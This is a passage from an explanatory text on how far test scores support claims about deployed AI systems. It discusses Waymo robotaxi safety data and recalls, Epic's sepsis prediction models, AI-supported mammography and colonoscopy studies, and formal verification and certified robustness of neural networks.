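If the taxis had driven all 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three would put the 95% upper limit at about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The US road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles. This national figure includes freeways and country roads, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that even a record with no fatal crashes would barely distinguish the taxis from the average driver.

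Federal crash reports include one death between June 2025 and May 2026, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report in the Arizona press. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo taxi and fell, and an oncoming car hit him. This crash has to be included in any count made regardless of fault. Counting one event instead of none raises the upper limit to about 1.7 per 100 million miles.

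Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test fatal crashes separately, and counts them together with serious injuries. Its mileage therefore supports the claim that its taxis have fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but not that they have fewer fatal ones. It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused those crashes, so the simulation cannot show a fatal error that only the software would make.

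### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly failed to stop on ordinary streets within their service areas. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by late November, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the bus turned off its lights or withdrew its arm. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. The software could therefore treat a waiting car as being in the bus's way and move it to clear the road, according to recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.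 That makes sense near a city bus trying to pull out, but not near a school bus with children crossing.

The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). This would have been a time-of-day restriction, one of the limits J3016 provides for. Waymo changed its software instead and finished the update by 17 November. The district said the company had "refused to cease operations" during those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. At least four more violations had occurred by late January 2026.

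The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot enforce rules, examined an incident from 12 January. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises its preliminary findings. At 7:55 am, during the hours the district had wanted kept free of the taxis, a taxi stopped for a bus with its signals on. Its system sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

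Here the software stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want, but the remote staff gave the wrong answer. Testing the driving software alone would have missed this failure, because the staff are part of the system's operating context.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the remedy failed.

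Waymo says its taxis behave better around school buses than people do. Human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year, though the school district has reportedly reduced that number. But they also encounter far more buses. A fair comparison requires the number of encounters for both, and Waymo has said only that its cars have thousands a week across the country.

None of the violations caused a collision, so they add nothing to the injury rates on Waymo's dashboard. A taxi in Santa Monica braked but struck a student who had run into the road between cars. The student reported only minor injuries, but the collision still counts as an injury crash. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the Infobae article that such aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that plays down unusual cases and traffic jams.

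### Dark traffic lights and closed lanes

A jam of this kind occurred in December 2025, when a major power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars. If the stated conditions include streets with dark traffic lights, the taxis failed inside their domain. If the conditions require working lights, the power cut put many taxis outside their domain at the same moment.

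Stopping is a reasonable minimum risk condition for one car that cannot handle its situation, but a whole fleet stopping at once can close streets that ambulances need. The usual error rate per mile is a poor measure of this risk because the failures are not independent. The rate is the same whether a thousand cars each stop once a year on different days, which is a nuisance, or all on the same evening, which is an emergency.

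Other recalls concerned the limits of the domain. In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because they might slow down but still drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). In June, it recalled 3,871 systems that might enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed. Waymo changed the scope of its operations while it worked on a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

In November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo issued two more recalls that month. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which an officer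 was temporarily hidden from view.

These restrictions show a practical use of a stated domain. Waymo could take its cars off freeways while keeping them on city streets, where the evidence was much better. The headline comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about them.

### When the product changes

The school bus recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. An update could change how the cars behaved while the streets and the stated conditions stayed the same. Waymo's comparison pools the miles of all its releases, which gives it enough crashes to analyse but does not test the newest version. By the rule of three, a new release would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it was safer than the human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

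Since 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes before making them, through what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended modifications, gives a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer doesn't need a new application to release updates that follow it.

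The developers of the X-ray classifier might plan to retrain it whenever a hospital buys a new scanner. Their protocol could require fresh films from 400 patients with pneumonia and a lower limit on sensitivity of at least 87%. A measured sensitivity of 94% would just pass, because the hold-out bound gives a margin of 6.8 points, which puts the lower limit at 87.2%. They would also need to test films from the old scanner, since the classifier can lose skill when it is retrained.

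The protocol should state how many attempts the developers get. If they test ten versions on the same 400 patients and release the best, the union bound widens the margin to 8.7 points. A measured sensitivity of 94% then supports a claim of only about 85%, and the update fails.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. These systems do not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered.

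Developers cannot use an FDA plan to give a device a new purpose. The developers could add a scanner under their plan, but for the classifier to find rib fractures as well, they would have to return to the FDA with evidence for that task.

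## How well do test scores hold up once a system is in use?

Evidence about a medical AI system can come in three stages. First, its developers report a score on data they collected. Researchers then test the finished system on patients from a hospital or period whose data were not used to build it, which is called external validation. Finally, a trial compares what happens to patients with and without the system. Success at one stage does not ensure success at the next. A system may predict an illness accurately but only after doctors have noticed it, or it may raise so many alarms that nurses ignore them.

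### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

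Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Its AUROC was only 0.63. With an alert at any score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
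| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Most of the correct alerts would not have helped, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. The other 183 had not been treated in time, which amounts to one such patient for every 38 alerts.

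Much of the gap between the two AUROCs comes from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

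The original model also took antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so this resembles the leakage in the invented pneumonia program that received patients' prescriptions.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said that the threshold was low, suited to a rapid response team willing to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. But the threshold cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC covers all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more sepsis cases. Epic had a stronger argument when it pointed to the 183 patients, whom the alerts might have helped.

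Other hospitals got different results from Michigan's. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of the original Epic sepsis model produced AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

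### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the model's threshold at each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

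| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. The revision was a clear improvement at all four sites, but no single threshold would have suited them all. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

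The 60% sensitivity at Michigan leaves out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by the end of the first hour. The researchers excluded them because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to 42%, as the last row of the table shows. Some of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need an alert.

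False alarms remain common. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours.

Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, ran the new version on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality rules, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance, so a hospital could quote any of the three as the model's performance.

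The choice of patients mattered even more. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC under the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89.

The two studies differ on how much the model adds to doctors' suspicions. The AUROC under the research definition also fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. There was no such fall when they kept only the scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. In the four health systems, using only scores from before any of these three orders lowered the AUROC by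 0.01 to 0.03.

### From a prediction to a treated patient

Neither validation shows whether patients fare better. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had tested this for the original model in a randomised study of emergency patients. The model scored every patient, but care teams could see the alerts for only half. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the final analysis covered 285 patients with sepsis whose care team could see the alerts and 313 whose team could not.

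The alerts, together with an automatic message to a pharmacist, cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Over the next 28 days, the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital rose from 22.5 days to 24.1. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said in a statement from Case Western Reserve University that earlier evaluations had tested the score in isolation, not as a care team would use it.

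A model with a poor record of predicting sepsis seems to have helped patients in one emergency department. The pharmacist's message may account for much of the benefit, since the study tested it only together with the alert. MetroHealth ended the study early because the results were good, and studies stopped for this reason tend to overstate the benefit. The analysis included only patients with sepsis, so it could not count the time staff spent on false alarms.

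A second trial in the review shows that an alert that predicts better does not necessarily have a larger effect. A hospital in Thailand tested a machine learning alert with an AUROC of 0.93, and the median time to antibiotics fell from 50 minutes to 46. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. This hospital already gave antibiotics much faster than MetroHealth did, so the alert had less delay to remove.

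### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence at the third stage comes from mammography. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the program used in the AI group marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

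*AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&Health, 2026) reports that, in early results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and screening detected 29% more cancers. But finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused illness, and a program could find many of these while missing dangerous ones.

For this reason the researchers also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer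 Rate* (2026). The researchers formally concluded that the AI process was "noninferior", meaning it was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance.

Some coverage went further: ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the observed difference, but it is based on only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. The claim that the AI process is about as safe as two radiologists is therefore much better supported than the claim that it prevents interval cancers.

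There is stronger evidence that screening with AI finds more of the cancers present. Standard screening had a sensitivity of 73.8%, and the other figures imply about 80% for the AI group, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to the clinical reference service epocrates, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The same figures imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by about 11. Later screening would probably have found some of the other 65, and some might never have caused harm. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

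Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike on average, so a difference in results beyond chance must come from the difference in screening. That difference included the AI program, the rule for choosing one reader or two, the marks on the image, and how Swedish radiologists responded to all of these. The trial is evidence about the whole combination and does not show how well the AI program would do alone, or whether the marks helped more than the risk scores.

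In the trial, two radiologists still read the mammograms that the program rated as high-risk. A clinic that used one radiologist with AI for every mammogram would therefore be using an untested process, although epocrates concludes from the trial that one radiologist with AI may be able to replace two. A country where one radiologist already reads each mammogram also could not expect to save 44% of the work.

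### How many devices have clinical evidence

Few AI devices have been through a trial like MASAI. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 FDA authorisations of AI devices. It found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%) and randomised trials for only 22.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined recalls among 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly involved devices without reported clinical validation.

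This pattern does not prove that skipping clinical tests causes recalls, because the untested devices may differ in other ways, such as how many hospitals use them. A recall can mean a software correction rather than the withdrawal of a product. The 890 devices without a recall are not necessarily sound, since a recall happens only after somebody notices an error and reports it. A doctor who sees a classifier miss one pneumonia cannot tell whether that was one of the expected 6% or a sign that the classifier has stopped working properly.

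### When patients or equipment change

Even a successful trial measures how a system performs with the patients, staff and machines of one period. Drift is a change in any of these over time, and it can involve any kind of distribution shift. A hospital might replace its scanners, or a new infection might produce shadows that no training image contained. If a hospital using the original Epic model opened a large cancer centre, its patients would become more like those at the hospitals where the model did worse, even though the software had stayed the same.

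Drift can be sudden. When Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for bowel cancer on 1 January 2022, participating clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations at four of these clinics nearly doubled within months, so an AI system there would have been used on a different mix of patients.

Drift is not inevitable, however. Dutta and colleagues trained the sepsis model on patient data from early 2023 and tracked its performance weekly from March to August 2024 without detecting a decline. Less than six months is a short time, but the finding counts against the idea that such models decay quickly wherever they are installed. Statistical monitoring is meant to detect when a model has begun to decay.

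### When the output changes the record

Drift can happen to any system, but when users act on a system's output, the system can also change its own data. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that the prediction influences the outcome it was meant to predict.

Suppose a sepsis model flags a patient, the doctors give antibiotics at once, and the patient never develops sepsis. The alert may have saved the patient's life, but it counts as a false alarm because the hospital's records show no sepsis.

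Suppose the model monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would develop sepsis without early treatment. It flags 150 patients, including 60 of those 100. In a silent test, where nobody sees the alerts, its sensitivity is 60% and 40% of its alerts are correct. Once doctors can see the alerts, they treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of the 60.

| | Silent test | Doctors prevent 30 cases | Doctors prevent all 60 |
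|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sepsis cases | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Recorded cases that the model flagged | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The more patients a model's alerts save, the worse the model appears, because the records show those patients staying well after itflagged them. If the developers then retrain it on these records, it will learn that patients with the warning signs mostly stay well, and the next version may stop flagging them.

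Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under the research definition of sepsis, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt both. Suppose that early treatment prevents no sepsis, but that 20 of the 90 false alarms lead to cultures and antibiotics for patients whose organs are failing for some other reason. The records will then contain 120 cases of sepsis, of which the model flagged 80. Its sensitivity appears to rise from 60% to 67%, and the share of correct alerts from 40% to 53%, although the model has not become better at finding sepsis.

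Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that showing clinicians the new model's alerts during the study may have inflated their results. They think the effect was probably small, because the rate of recorded sepsis did not change after the new version went live and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. The stable rate supports this but doesn't prove it, since prevented cases and wrongly recorded ones could cancel out. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

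*An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection*, a before-and-after study, shows an effect of this kind on the records. After hospital wards began using an AI sepsis system, the share of stays with a billing code for sepsis rose from 2.62% to 4.48%. Over the same period, an automated count of probable cases hardly changed, from 9.23% to 9.24%. On wards without the system, coding did not change significantly. The staff had probably become better at recording sepsis. But anyone who trained or tested a model on the billing codes would see a large rise in sepsis, even though it had not become more common.

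The MetroHealth study avoided the problem by silencing the alerts for a random half of patients. Those patients' records show what happens when nobody acts on the score, so they can serve as a fair test set. However, this means some patients go without an alert that might have helped them, which becomes harder to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts help.

### When users come to rely on the system

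A system can also change how its users work. Suppose the hospital buys the invented X-ray classifier as a second reader. The classifier misses 6% of pneumonias, and a radiologist working alone misses 15%. If their errors are independent and either one can flag a film, the pair misses only 0.9%. But if the radiologist gradually stops looking closely at films the classifier has cleared, the pair misses at least 6%, even though the classifier's test score hasn't changed.

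Over a longer period, users might also lose some of the skill they need when the system is off. Researchers call this deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI programs can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

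In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared the three months before the program was introduced with the three months after.

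| Period | AI program | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was six percentage points lower after the program was introduced than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who are used to the program's help become less motivated and less focused without it. As support, they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when such a program was running.

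If they are right, some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. A trial that compared only the last two rows of the table would show a gain of 2.9 points with the program, even though both rates are lower than the rate before anyone used it. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that this is hard to establish for earlier trials without checking whether the doctors in their comparison groups had used AI.

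The Polish study cannot show that AI caused the decline, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it or go without. The clinics introduced AI within weeks of the suspension of the national screening programme, and the suspension changed both the patients and the workload. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no data on how long examinations took. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients were examined, which limits how well any analysis can adjust for the change in patients.

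Another reason for caution is that detection was somewhat lower even on days with the program than before its introduction, although that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would affect both kinds of day, but lost skill alone would explain a fall on days without the program more easily than a fall on days with it. Any harm to patients is also uncertain, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change and the doctors found slightly more cancers in the second period.

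A later study in Norway found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
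|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their detection rate stayed above its starting point after the program was removed, but the difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the 476 examinations in the last period, which raised the group's overall rate. The experienced doctors, who are more like those in the Polish study, showed no gain and no clear loss. The margin of error for them includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a large loss of skill is less likely but a moderate one is still possible. The study also used a different AI program and measure of detection from the Polish study and, like it, had no comparison group of doctors who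 never used AI.

Even the immediate benefit of these programs varies with the setting. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. When her unit at Stanford tried a program for three months in ordinary practice, the rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the unit stopped using the program.

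Researchers could separate deskilling from the other explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then measuring how well both groups perform without it. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work under both conditions in random order.

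## Can verification, prediction sets or monitoring extend the guarantee?

A test score supports a claim about average error on one input distribution. Other methods provide different guarantees, and some need no assumption about the distribution.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Every input in a stated region gives an output that meets a stated condition | An exact description of the network, the region and the condition |
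| Randomized smoothing | No change to an input below a calculated size alters the output | Many runs of the classifier on noisy copies of that input |
| Conformal prediction | A set of labels includes the correct one in, for example, 90% of cases | Labelled cases that are interchangeable with the new ones |
| Sequential monitoring | A false alarm about a rising error rate is unlikely, however long the monitoring lasts | Correct labels for a fair sample of the cases in use |

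None of the four guarantees that the invented X-ray classifier will be right about a second hospital's patients.

### Checking every input in a region

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn when another aircraft (the intruder) comes too close. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. That may be too much for the computers on board, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

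Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, even no failures in that many encounters would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 500,000, and that limit would apply only to encounters like the simulated ones.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can check a neural network on infinitely many inputs at once. The user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never 'clear of conflict'". The program then either finds an input in the region that breaks the condition, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it, or proves that there is none.

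The difficulty comes from the network's 300 internal units, called ReLUs. Each adds up weighted numbers from the layer before and passes on the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. If we knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a standard method called linear programming could settle the question. But 300 units with two cases each give about 10^90 combinations.

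A tiny network shows how a program can avoid most of them. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, one unit computes a = ReLU(x), another computes b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is a − b. The condition is that the output never exceeds 0.6. Since a is at most 1 and b is at least 0, the output is at most 1, which is not enough. The program therefore splits the problem on b:

- If x is at most 0.5, b is 0 and the output is x, so it is at most 0.5.
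- If x is above 0.5, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5.

The condition holds in both cases, so it holds for every x between 0 and 1. The program never has to split on a, because x is never negative. Similarly, Reluplex often had to split on only about 10% of the units in the ACAS Xu networks, because the limits it had derived by then settled the rest. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

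In 2017, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove the condition about an approaching intruder for all 42 networks on which they checked it. They also proved a property about distant, slower intruders for 41 networks, which took more than four days of computing, but Reluplex ran out of time on four others. Reluplex also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, so they planned to retrain it.

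Verification has become much faster since then. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a contest that included 186 questions about the same 45 networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question. Three programs settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, also proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters.

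Verification faces obstacles other than size. The contest also included 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs. Two of these networks are more than 95% accurate on German signs. Each question was whether small changes to a photograph could alter the network's answer. No program ruled this out in any of the 45 cases, and the best program found changes that altered the answer in 36. The best program settled 38 of the 60 questions in a set that the organisers had chosen partly for difficulty.

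### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a network covers only the property somebody wrote down, which may be the wrong one. Katz and colleagues also tested whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the intruder was distant and slower, and found that it could in 35 networks. They later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, so the property was too strict. A property that is too weak is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look further.

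All the ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They started from every situation where the two aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to see whether any path led there from a safe distance. To make the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings, and used finer rounding whenever the analysis failed to prove safety.

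They made the task easy for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, they found encounters in which the original, unrounded networks let the aircraft come that close. They could prove that the rounded version was safe when they set tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. The prototype therefore had many proven properties but still failed at its purpose under ideal conditions. Real sensors would add errors that neither analysis covers.

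The verification program can also be wrong. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and one early prototype did so 955 times. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. One program, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while the next best program returned 123. No other program found a counterexample to ACT's proofs, but the designers of those questions had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest.

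Rounding is a further complication. A proof usually concerns the network's output in exact arithmetic, while the installed network rounds at every step, in an order that depends on the hardware. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier tested. The researchers designed them to mislead verifiers, so the result does not suggest that proofs about ordinary networks often fail this way. It does mean that a hospital or an airline could not rely on a proof about a network from a supplier it did not trust.

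Verification suits ACAS Xu because its inputs are five meaningful quantities. The X-ray classifier's inputs are tens of thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of them show pneumonia. For images, researchers therefore mostly verify the more modest property that small changes to one particular image do not alter the answer.

### A certified radius around one image

Researchers call a classifier certifiably robust if they can prove that its answer for an image stays the same under any change no larger than a set size. Many earlier defences against adversarial examples had no such proof and, like the defended Go programs, worked only until somebody found a stronger attack.

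The usual summary is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly, with proof that no permitted change alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. Each pixel may change by the stated number of brightness levels out of 255.

| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
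|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, with 200 classes | 1 level | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The guarantee comes with lower accuracy. The best ordinary network in the rebuilt-test-set experiment scored 98.4% on the original CIFAR-10 images, well above the 83.5% here. Certified accuracy is also a test score. Each proof holds without assumptions about the distribution, but expecting 66% certified accuracy on future images requires the i.i.d. assumption again.

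Randomized smoothing gives a certificate without analysing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from any existing one. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random noise to every pixel, runs the old classifier on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).

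Suppose there are two labels, and the old classifier gives the more common one with probability p. Then the new classifier's answer is the same for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. To measure the distance between two images, put brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, square the difference at each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root.

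The proof considers the worst classifier that is consistent with p. Moving the image a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. The label's probability falls fastest if the old classifier switches labels at a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The probability then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). It stays above one half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p), so the label remains the most common one. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the old classifier.

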